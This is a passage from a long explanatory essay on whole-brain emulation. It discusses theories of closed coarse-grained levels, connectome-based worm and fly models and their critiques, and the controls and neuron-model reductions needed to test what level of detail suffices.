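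Rosas and colleagues try to describe what a closed level computes. They distinguish three kinds of closure, including informational and causal closure. Informational closure is the same condition as dynamical independence. Causal closure means that the coarse level includes every distinction that affects the coarse future, so someone could control the system as well as possible by working only at that level. *Emergence* (2025) illustrates this with software, where changing a program's code reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is informationally closed if and only if it is causally closed.

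Their third kind, computational closure, is defined using ε-machines (this ε is unrelated to the one above). Each state of an ε-machine groups together all the histories that lead to the same forecast, and the states contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future. A coarse description is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-grained version of the detailed system's ε-machine. Rosas and colleagues can use these machines to arrange closed levels in a hierarchy that shows which computations happen at which level, which levels duplicate one another, and which consist of noise and compute nothing.

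For descriptions that coarse-grain only the present state, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. The second chain is a counterexample. Its long-run record looks like coin tosses, which a machine with only one state can produce. A one-state machine is a coarse-grained version of any machine, so the record is self-contained even though it leaves out the difference between a and b. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example with four states, where the coarse record looks like tosses of a fair coin although the detailed state determines every toss in advance. Similarly, what looks like noise in a coarse recording of a brain could be the effect of finer detail.

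These definitions let a coarse description use its own past states, which can make up for missing detail. Suppose a system cycles through states a, b, c and d, but an observer sees both a and b as A, and both c and d as B. The observer records A, A, B, B, A, A and so on. The current observation doesn't determine the next one, but the last two together do. A model synapse with an extra variable for recent use works similarly, because the variable stands in for chemistry that the model leaves out.

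Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence addresses a different question, namely which level has the strongest causal relationships. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this with effective information, which is the number of bits the next state gives about the current one when the system is set to each of its states equally often. In his example, a system has eight states, of which the first seven lead at random to any of those seven and the eighth always leads to itself. Effective information is about 0.54 bits for this detailed description (Hoel prints 0.55). Merging the first seven states leaves out the random jumps among them. Each of the two remaining states then leads only to itself, which raises effective information to 1 bit, so the merged description is better on this measure.

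*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) applies this idea to neurons. An incoming signal can't guarantee one exact exchange of ions across the membrane, because the ions move partly at random, but it may guarantee that the neuron fires.

A coarse description can be closed without showing causal emergence. If we merge a with c and b with d in the earlier cycle through a, b, c and d, the coarse description alternates between two states. It is perfectly closed, but effective information falls from 2 bits to 1. Someone who wants correct behaviour needs closure and can ignore which level scores best as a cause. The theories still overlap, since *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) requires a coarse description to behave identically or similarly to the system beneath it, and Hoel's 2025 version discards descriptions that don't.

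Barnett and Seth object that setting a system to all its states equally often is unphysical, and that many continuous systems have no such even distribution. Hoel acknowledges this criticism of the original measure. His new version uses how sufficient and necessary causes are for their effects, and divides causal contribution among many levels instead of choosing one. It still treats all states as equally likely interventions, so I doubt it fully answers the objection.

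 Other researchers have adapted causal emergence within integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

None of these theories yet gives builders a practical way to find the brain's cut-off level. Rosas and colleagues say their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems because the ε-machines may be too big to estimate.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Scale separation" can mean that two processes differ greatly in size, that they differ greatly in speed, that a coarse description is closed, or that the details don't matter for a particular purpose. These claims are largely independent.

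A difference in size between two levels does not guarantee scale separation, because a system can amplify small events. In a Geiger counter, the decay of a single atomic nucleus produces a click loud enough to hear across a room. Brains can amplify small events too. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions.

A difference in speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for closure. In the gas model, the count changes every time a molecule changes chambers, so the coarse description changes as fast as the detailed one, but it is still closed. In the equations with the unstable y, the speeds differ hugely, but the shortcut fails.

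Some purposes do not require closure. The second chain is not closed when a and b are merged, but a coarse model still gets the long-run frequency of c exactly right, at 40 per cent. The same model is inadequate when the goal is the best forecast of the next step.

The roadmap's hypothesis is about purpose, since it says "functionally sensitive", but its argument starts from differences in size, energy and time. In the brain, smaller processes aren't reliably faster. Gene activity involves single molecules and can take hours to change a cell, while a spike travels the length of an axon in milliseconds. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes processes that range from less than a millisecond to learning over days or years. Because so many processes fall in between, the brain probably resembles turbulence more than a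 laser. There could still be a cut-off, but nobody can infer one from the range of scales alone.

### Why chaos and noise don't settle the matter

In a chaotic system, even the smallest omitted detail eventually changes what happens, so chaos seems to threaten any cut-off. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard is meant to deal with this by requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Suppose errors double at every step. A model that starts with an error of one millionth will be completely wrong after about twenty steps. But if noise disturbs the original by one thousandth at every step, two runs of the original from the same starting point will differ completely after about ten steps, so even the original would not repeat the path that the model fails to follow.

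A noisy system can also have exact closure. The gas model is random at every step, yet the count follows its own law exactly. A coarse model may need noise of the right strength and kind, but it doesn't have to reproduce each random event.

But the softer standard has two weaknesses. First, something that looks like noise may not be noise. If the difference between a and b in the second chain stored part of a memory, a model that replaced it with a biased coin would have the right statistics but lose the memory.

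The second is that small errors can add up even when noise cancels out. If a neuron has 10,000 equal inputs that each vary randomly and independently by 10 per cent, the variations mostly cancel, and the total varies by only 0.1 per cent. If a model makes every input 1 per cent too strong, the total is also 1 per cent too strong. The error is a tenth of the noise at each synapse but ten times the noise in the total. The comparison with noise therefore has to cover whole circuits as well as single components.

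### Would a missing cut-off make emulation impossible?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation is infeasible without a cut-off because influences from smaller scales would keep interfering with the dynamics at whatever scale the model used, so the model could never be an emulation. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that emulation would be "severely limited or infeasible" if separation did not occur at a coarse enough scale.

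The cautious version is better, because if a model fails due to influences from below its scale, researchers can include them and try again at a finer level. Emulation would be impossible in principle only if the brain depended on something that no computable description captures, even one of atoms or quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of likely cut-offs includes the atom.

In practice, the difference may not help much. Level 10 needs 10⁴³ operations per second, so a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to emulate one second of brain time, and no known scanner could supply the data. If levels 4 to 6 all failed, emulation would become much harder, and at some point infeasible on any foreseeable machine. The obstacle would be the computing and scanning required, which the roadmap covers with separate assumptions. A failure might also affect only certain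 synapses, in which case the mixture of levels that Koene expected would be enough.

### How to test for a cut-off

The roadmap proposes that researchers compare small emulations at several levels with the original tissue. An emulation needs to predict only the properties that matter for the tissue's computations. If it succeeds, Sandberg and Bostrom infer that the emulated subsystem has a sufficient cut-off at the emulation's level or a coarser one.

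A success therefore shows that a level is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. If a level 5 model of a retina works, level 4 might have worked too. To show that the extra detail is necessary, researchers would also have to show that the best possible level 4 model fails. Failures are harder to interpret, because the wiring, the measurements or the program could be at fault instead of the level. A finer model also has more adjustable parameters, so it may fit the recordings better only because it is more flexible. It would be fairer to compare how well the models predict recordings that neither was fitted to. Even then, a result for the retina may not hold for the hippocampus.

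The comparison should include interventions, because passive recordings of the second chain would never reveal that the coarse model had left something out. But if an experimenter repeatedly put the system into state b, c would follow 60 per cent of the time, while the model would predict 40 per cent. This is another reason to do the stimulation experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues want, with the same stimulation applied to the model.

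For whole emulations, Linssen and Koene, who work at Carboncopies, propose large sets of standard tests. They assume that emulation is feasible and ask how to choose among designs. Some of their tests compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly neurons synchronise, and how the network responds to stimuli. These tests can reveal faults in the software as well as in the modelled biology. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons may synchronise artificially, an effect that gradually disappears as the steps are shortened.

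Other tests come from psychology. The emulation might have to find its way through a maze, remember which letter appeared several steps earlier in a sequence, or name the colour of the ink in which a conflicting colour word is printed. Personal tests would cover the individual's memories and professional skills. The emulation should match the original person's results, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the upload, since living without a biological body could change someone's personality.

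They also describe a trade-off between detail and computation, whereas the roadmap looks for a cut-off. Reducing the number of compartments in a neuron model increases the error gradually, and there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough. The cut-off level may therefore depend on how much error people will accept.

No standard set of tests for fidelity exists yet, and Linssen and Koene consider passing even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient to establish it. Some processes, such as the local regulation of blood flow, might affect behaviour so subtly that only a test designed for them would reveal that they were missing.

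## How much can be reproduced from the wiring diagram alone?

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000. Both animals have a nearly complete connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, so researchers can model every neuron and compare the result with the living animal. Most of these models belong roughly at level 4 of the roadmap, but many neurons in the worm and in the fly's visual system don't spike, so modellers give those the continuous activity used at level 3.

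Connectomes come from electron microscope images of dead tissue. They don't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how easily the receiving neuron fires. The review *Connectomes* therefore calls a simulation built on a connectome "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain. Modellers have to guess the missing values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them to data. A model with enough fitted values may succeed even if its wiring is wrong.

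### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the diagram predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms so that every neuron contained proteins that let a laser activate it and another protein that glows more brightly when the neuron becomes active. They activated a single neuron in the head every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, and recorded the others.

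Measurements from the 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through neurons in between.

To find out what the anatomy predicted, Randi and colleagues built a model with connection strengths from synapse counts, signs from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the same neurons in the model. The pairs with the largest predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but the model predicted the size of individual responses very badly. Its R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was below zero, so it did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the recordings, without adding any connections, improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

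Some of the missing signals bypass synapses and diffuse through the fluid between cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this signaling, and the results agreed slightly better with the anatomy. The effect was clearest in a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron for which the model had predicted none. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that had a reliable connection in normal worms and reliably lacked one in the mutants.

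The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for a normal worm. The anatomical model also relied on assumed numbers, so a bad prediction may come from those numbers rather than the wiring. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on any model, because in many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse, one reliably failed to respond to the other.

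A later model of the same worm did much better. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used a very simple rule:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + input + noise

Here x lists the activity of all the neurons, and each entry of the table A is the strength of one connection. An entry can differ from zero only if the connectome contains that synapse. The team fitted the strengths to stimulation recordings and then predicted the responses of worms left out of the fitting. The model's predictions correlated with these responses 92 per cent as strongly as the responses of different groups of worms correlated with each other. If two groups' responses had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the model would reach about 0.46. Models with a shuffled connectome did far worse, and adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions.

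The apparent conflict between the two results comes partly from how the models set connection strengths. Both used the same list of possible connections, but Creamer and colleagues learned the strengths from activity, while Randi and colleagues took them mainly from anatomy. The list seems very informative, and the synapse count seems a poor guide to strength. The fitting method must also matter, because Randi and colleagues also tried fitting the strengths, under simplifying assumptions, with less success.

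It is harder to say what happened to the signals outside synapses. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Creamer says that such signalling may be very important for an individual connection even if it accounts for little of the total, and that differences between worms could hide some of it. The fitted model may also attribute these chemical signals to synapses. RID can reach one of its responding neurons, URX, in two synaptic steps, and a fit that strengthened both steps would reproduce URX's response through the wrong mechanism. For that pathway, the model would be a simulation and not an emulation. The mutants could test this, because a model with this fault would wrongly predict that URX still responds when the chemical release is gone.

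### One constant for a whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, fitted almost nothing. Their model contains 127,400 neurons of the fly's central brain, all with identical properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total gets high enough. Two equations describe it between spikes:

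dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T  
dg/dt = −g / τ

The voltage is v, and V is its resting value of −52 millivolts. The variable g is the combined push from incoming synapses. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. The simulation proceeds as follows:

1. Without input, v drifts back towards −52 millivolts.
2. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The change is the number of synapses between the two neurons, times 0.275 millivolts, with a plus sign if the upstream neuron excites and a minus sign if it inhibits.
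3. While g lasts, it pulls v up or down.
4. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

Solving the equations shows that a single spike raises v by at most 0.16 times the jump in g, or about 0.04 millivolts per synapse, with the peak roughly nine milliseconds later. The neuron fires only when v has risen 7 millivolts, so one upstream spike would be enough only if it arrived through about 162 synapses. A steady 100 spikes per second through 51 synapses would also bring the voltage up to the threshold on average.

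The synapse counts come from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images, and the transmitter determines the sign of its synapses. The other constants come from earlier measurements and models, except for the 0.275 millivolts. Shiu and colleagues chose that number so that strong stimulation of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

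The researchers then stimulated sensory neurons in the model and noted which others fired. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make the proboscis extend. All ten responded in the model, and eight could activate MN9. Using the model, the researchers identified three of the five types that real flies need for this behaviour.

The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. Taste neurons known as Ir94e were thought to attract flies to food, but in the model they suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. When the team activated these neurons with light in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water. Another prediction concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103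 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 activated it robustly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The difference in synapse count looks too small to explain this. In the model, the group with 78 also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to the same target, and silencing those three let the group activate it.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of 164 testable predictions were correct. Most were yes-or-no predictions, and 106 came from a single experiment. In that experiment, the team activated one cell type at a time and watched whether the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, lifted.

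| | Lifted in flies | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. Always answering "no" would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent, because only 14 of the types lift the rostrum. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct and they identified 10 of those 14 types. Excluding this experiment, accuracy on the remaining 58 predictions was 84 per cent. Futurism later wrote that the model predicted the motor behaviour of a simulated fly with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure probably comes from this table, which covers one movement in real flies.

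The wiring clearly contributes to the result. With the real connectome, sugar stimulation activated MN9 in every run. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs. The test would have been stricter if the team had tuned the free constant separately for each shuffled network, but raising or lowering that constant by 30 per cent in the real network reduced accuracy only to 88 or 85 per cent.

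The model's results also depend on which synapses are treated as excitatory and which as inhibitory. When the modellers treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the rate of false positives in the proboscis experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent. Microscope images cannot establish whether a particular glutamate synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, so Shiu and colleagues relied on earlier experiments.

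Some of the model's mistakes follow from its simplifications. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron activated on its own has nothing to inhibit. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and the model didn't predict this. It also failed on Usnea, a type that seems to work through chemical messengers the model omits. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the absolute firing rates and interpret only large differences between conditions. So the result supports level 4 for the narrow purpose of predicting which neurons drive which others in short circuits from a sense organ to a movement.

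### The same wiring with opposite behaviour

The wiring alone was not enough to reproduce motion detection, which depends on timing. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that processes motion. The model's 734 free parameters are the speed and resting voltage of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse for each kind of connection. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate more than a million parameters.

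The researchers set the network's parameters by training it to estimate the direction and speed of motion at each point in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neural activity. A small extra network, the decoder, converted the modelled neurons' activity into these estimates. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion without the modelled neurons.

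Training produced 50 versions of the network with the same wiring but different parameters. The team compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types where the answer is known, the median of the ten correctly predicted whether the cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. T4 and T5 neurons also detected the direction of motion in the models, as the real ones do, although nothing in the training had labelled them as motion detectors.

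Lappalainen and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. Networks with the full wiring but random parameters still predicted which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, but were poor at predicting cells' preferences for direction of motion. Networks trained on the task with only the average wiring between cell types predicted neural activity poorly. Predictions did not get worse when the four subtypes of T4 shared one set of parameters and the four subtypes of T5 shared another. But when all excitatory neurons shared one set and all inhibitory neurons another, the predictions were as poor as with random parameters. This is a direct search for a cut-off, at least for one circuit and one task, and it shows that only some differences between cell types matter.

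The 50 versions also differed in how T4c behaved, a neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies. In some versions it responded most to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The average errors of these three groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the networks with the direction backwards were only 0.4 per cent worse than the correct ones. All the versions had the same wiring and performed almost equally well, but they worked differently inside, so only some of them can be emulations of this circuit.

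A few recordings can settle such cases. In the versions where T4c preferred downward motion, two of its input neurons also had reversed preferences for light and dark, so recording from either input, or from T4c itself, would rule these versions out. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general problem. They used an artificial network in place of the brain and trained a copy with the same connection strengths, but unknown properties of individual neurons, to reproduce its activity.

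Two neurons are enough to show why this is difficult. Suppose that x and y excite each other equally, and that both have the same unknown sensitivity s:

dx/dt = −x + s y  
dy/dt = −y + s x

If x and y start out equal, both change at the rate s − 1. With the same wiring, the activity dies away when s = 0.5 and grows until something stops it when s = 1.5. But a brief recording of x is enough to work out s, and so to predict y.

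Larger networks behave similarly. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarizes this theoretical work as showing that the wiring allows many kinds of activity, and that recordings from a small subset of neurons can rule out the wrong ones. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the number of neurons to record depends much more on how many independent patterns the activity contains than on the size of the network. This would greatly help anyone modeling a large brain, where recording every neuron isn't feasible. The result assumes that the copy's equations have the right form and lack only a few numbers, which was true of the artificial networks but may not be true of a model of a real brain.

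Lappalainen and colleagues ran a related test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they used only which connections existed, and not their strengths, the median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 in networks with 10 per cent of possible connections, but 0.38 in those with 80 per cent. When they also used estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density tested. Real brains have relatively few of their possible connections, which makes their activity easier to predict from the wiring diagram alone.

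### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as an integration of published parts and lists many of its limitations.

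The brain combines the model by Shiu, who now works for the company, with Lappalainen's model of the visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. If a leg touches virtual sugar, the program stimulates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. It then reads a few of the brain's output neurons and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn", "walk faster" or "groom".

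Most of the visible skill is in the body, where separate controllers move the legs once they receive an instruction. Eon trained or adapted these controllers to imitate real flies. It uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to the rest of its nervous system, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of those few affects, for example, the speed of turning. The company calls vision "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

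Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the lifelike gait is no evidence for the brain model. The brain model contributes the choice of behaviour, such as eating in response to sugar. The wiring probably does matter for that choice, since Shiu's shuffled networks almost never passed the sugar signal on to MN9. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without a simulated body.

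The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to join the parts together. In its own account, Eon mentions trained controllers but says it set the links between brain and body by hand. Srinivas Turaga, one of the neuroscientists behind the visual-system model, points out in the Transmitter article that a random network connected in this way might also produce a walking fly. Shiu largely accepts the criticism and would prefer to call the result a digital twin or an embodied model.

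### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted an experiment that showed the problem clearly. *The digital sphinx* describes a virtual animal with a worm's nervous system and a fly's body. The team had started work on it a few months earlier, after seeing several proposals for similar fly models.

The team modeled the worm's 302 neurons with continuous activity, setting connection strengths from synapse counts and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from transmitters. The fly's six legs had 42 actuators to apply force at the joints, and 148 sensors reported the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The team fed a random mixture of these sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally senses. They trained neither this input nor the worm network.

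All the learning took place in the decoder, an artificial neural network that translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Deep reinforcement learning adjusted the decoder so that the virtual joints followed the recorded movements of real walking flies more closely. The resulting walk was highly realistic, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs.

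A worm has no legs and moves by bending its body from side to side, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking like a fly. According to the team, the worm network only had to supply activity rich enough for the decoder to use, and a randomly connected network would have done just as well. The leg sensors probably helped a great deal, because their signals continuously tracked how far each step had progressed. This rhythm passed through the worm's neurons to the decoder, which could learn the right force for each moment of the step.

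The three eLife reviewers thought the warning was justified but wanted a more careful argument. One pointed out that the team had not tried a random network, and asked them to test one, along with a shuffled worm connectome and some simpler system in place of the worm. The same reviewer wanted the warning to cover any model with many fitted parameters, however they were fitted, and noted that copying a short stretch of movement may be fairly easy.

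Another reviewer doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a rhythm-producing circuit in that wiring. The third reviewer made a similar point and suspected that the trick would be harder to repeat with visual navigation, which needs more than a repeating cycle. These objections are fair and weaken the claim that the model is scientifically meaningless, but not the case against using the walk as evidence of a successful emulation, because even a real worm rhythm would be the wrong cause of a fly's steps.

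The third reviewer also asked what would have happened if the team had used a fly brain and connected the senses correctly. The walk would have looked the same, so other tests would be needed to tell whether the trained model was meaningful.

Two newer connectomes cover both the fly's brain and its ventral nerve cord, which is the counterpart of our spinal cord and contains the circuits that move the legs. BANC (short for "brain and nerve cord") comes from a female. MaleCNS covers the central nervous system of a male and was produced at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, with help from Google. With these connectomes, modellers can in principle follow a signal from the eye or antenna all the way to the motor neurons of the legs without having to invent the connections in between.

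After the release of MaleCNS, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, or controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations. Most of those he could check did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw, and its creator said it had been trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the strengths of the connectome's own connections. Mineault considers the wiring "beside the point" in such cases, but he welcomes the public interest and thinks some real science may come of it.

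### Which controls would show that the wiring matters

Behaviour is evidence for a level of emulation only if the fitted parts could not have produced it with the wrong wiring. One measure of this evidence is the chance of success with the right wiring divided by the chance with the wrong wiring. In Shiu's sugar test, the real connectome succeeded every time and the shuffled ones 1 time in 100, so the ratio is about 100. If a trained decoder could make 99 per cent of real connectomes walk and 98 per cent of random ones, the ratio would be 1.01, and walking would be almost no evidence about the wiring.

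The obvious control is therefore to shuffle the connectome and retrain everything else with the same effort. Retraining is essential because a decoder adapted to one network will usually fail with another, even if neither network does anything useful. Another useful control is to remove the connectome and connect the sensors directly to the decoder. In a similar test, Lappalainen and colleagues showed that their decoder alone was worse at detecting motion than the whole model.

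The method of shuffling determines what the control can show. A completely random network keeps none of the original wiring's structure, so if the real wiring outperforms it, that proves only that some feature of the wiring matters. A stricter shuffle keeps the number of connections between each pair of cell types and changes only which individual neurons they join. If the model still works, the coarser description by cell types was sufficient for the task, and the builder can leave out the individual connections. A graded series of shuffles therefore tests for the cut-off level.

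Shuffling can't detect a model that has the right wiring but the wrong dynamics, such as the networks in which T4c preferred downward motion. To detect one, researchers have to freeze the model, including its decoder, silence or stimulate neurons in ways not used in the fitting, and compare the predicted effects with those of the same intervention in a living animal. This test was impossible in *The digital sphinx*, because no neuron in a fly corresponds to a given neuron in the worm. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that, for the mouse cortex, networks with biological constraints generalised better to such interventions than standard artificial networks did.

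| Model | What was fitted or chosen | With the wrong wiring | Interventions left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creamer and colleagues, worm | Strength of every connection | Much worse | Predicted well, in new worms |
| Shiu and colleagues, fly | One constant | Worked in 1 of 100 runs | Mostly correct, for feeding and grooming |
| Lappalainen and colleagues, fly vision | 734 parameters and a decoder | Poor with only cell-type wiring | Compared with recorded responses to images instead |
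| Eon Systems, fly with body | Walking controllers and hand-set links | None reported | None reported |
| *The digital sphinx* | Decoder for the legs | Walked realistically | None |

The evidence is stronger for the models without bodies and weakest for the most lifelike ones. Even the better-supported models meet only a small part of the roadmap's requirements. Their synapses stay fixed while the model runs, so none of them can learn from experience, which criterion 4 requires. They also largely omit hunger and other internal states, which change how a real fly reacts to the same taste.

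Flies may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that wiring determines much of what their circuits do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A constant that works for every synapse in a fly may therefore work less well in a mouse, where experience has adjusted the strengths of individual synapses.

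## What does a simplified neuron leave out?

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues represents every neuron as a single point with one voltage, which was mostly good enough for predicting which neurons make a fly feed. The pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the mammalian cortex, is harder to represent this way. It receives thousands of synapses spread over a tree of dendrites, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can be very different from that at the cell body. Representing that difference requires a compartmental model (level 5) instead of a point neuron (level 4).

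### From one equation to many segments

In electrical terms, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron of level 4 follows this equation:

C dV/dt = g_L (E_L − V) + I

V is the voltage across the membrane, and I is the current arriving from synapses. The capacitance C is the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. The leak term pulls V back towards its resting value E_L, and the conductance g_L sets how strongly it pulls. Dividing the equation by g_L gives the voltage equation of the fly model, where the time constant C/g_L is 20 milliseconds. The equation never produces a spike, so the program adds the spike and the reset when V reaches a threshold, as in the fly model.

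Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equation of 1952 does produce the spike, because it includes the two kinds of ion channel responsible:

C dV/dt = g_L (E_L − V) + g_Na m³h (E_Na − V) + g_K n⁴ (E_K − V) + I

Sodium channels pull the voltage up towards E_Na, at about +50 millivolts, and potassium channels pull it down towards E_K, at about −77. The conductances g_Na and g_K apply when every channel is open. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and give the share of the channels' gates that are open. A potassium channel conducts only when all four of its gates are open, which is why n appears to the fourth power. If each gate is open half the time, only one channel in 16 conducts. Each gate variable has an equation of its own, for example

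dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n) / τ(V)

so n drifts towards a value n∞ that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage.

When input raises V, the m gates open within a fraction of a millisecond, sodium flows in, and the rising voltage opens more m gates. Slightly later, the h gates shut the sodium channels and the n gates let potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that computing a single spike in 1952 took eight hours with a hand-cranked calculator.

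A compartmental model gives each small segment of the neuron an equation like this and adds the current from neighbouring segments:

C dVᵢ/dt = (membrane and synaptic currents in segment i) + Σ gᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

The sum runs over the segments j that touch segment i, and current flows between two segments from higher voltage to lower. *Neurons with dendrites can perform linearly separable computations* uses one of the smallest such models, with a cell body and two dendrites of four segments each, so it has nine voltages instead of one.

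The usual guideline is to make each segment a tenth to a twentieth of the dendrite's length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage fades to 37 per cent. If segments are a twentieth of the length constant, voltages in neighbouring segments differ by about 5 per cent. Typical length constants of 2 to 5 millimetres would allow segments of 100 micrometres or more, but heavily branched neurons need segments of 10 micrometres or less.

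The extra voltages matter because a synapse's current, g_s (E_s − V), depends on the local voltage V and shrinks as V approaches the synapse's reversal potential E_s. Suppose E_s is 70 millivolts above rest and an open synapse has the same conductance as the local leak. One active synapse then raises its segment's voltage by 35 millivolts. Two in the same segment raise it by only 47, while two in distant segments raise each by 35, or 70 in total. If each segment passes on the same fraction of its voltage to the cell body, two synapses in the same segment have a third less effect there than two in distant segments. A point neuron can't represent this difference, because all its synapses are in the same place.

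If a neuron's dendrites are passive, meaning that they contain no voltage-gated channels, a method of Wilfrid Rall's can sometimes replace the whole dendritic tree with one cylinder. *How neuronal morphology impacts the synchronisation state of neuronal networks* uses this method. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that the method works for neurons in general.

### What a good reduction saves

The roadmap includes a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many firing features each model could reproduce, such as bursts or adaptation to a steady input, and how many operations it needed per millisecond of brain time. These are four of his eleven models:

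| Model | Features reproduced | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 5 | 10 |
| Izhikevich's two-variable model | 21 | 13 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 19 | 1,200 |

The integrate-and-fire neuron is 240 times cheaper than Hodgkin and Huxley's but loses most of the firing patterns. Izhikevich's own model needs only eight more operations than the cheapest one and reproduces all the features on his list. (He drew up the list himself, so it may flatter his model a little.) Its equations are

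dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I  
du/dt = a(bv − u)

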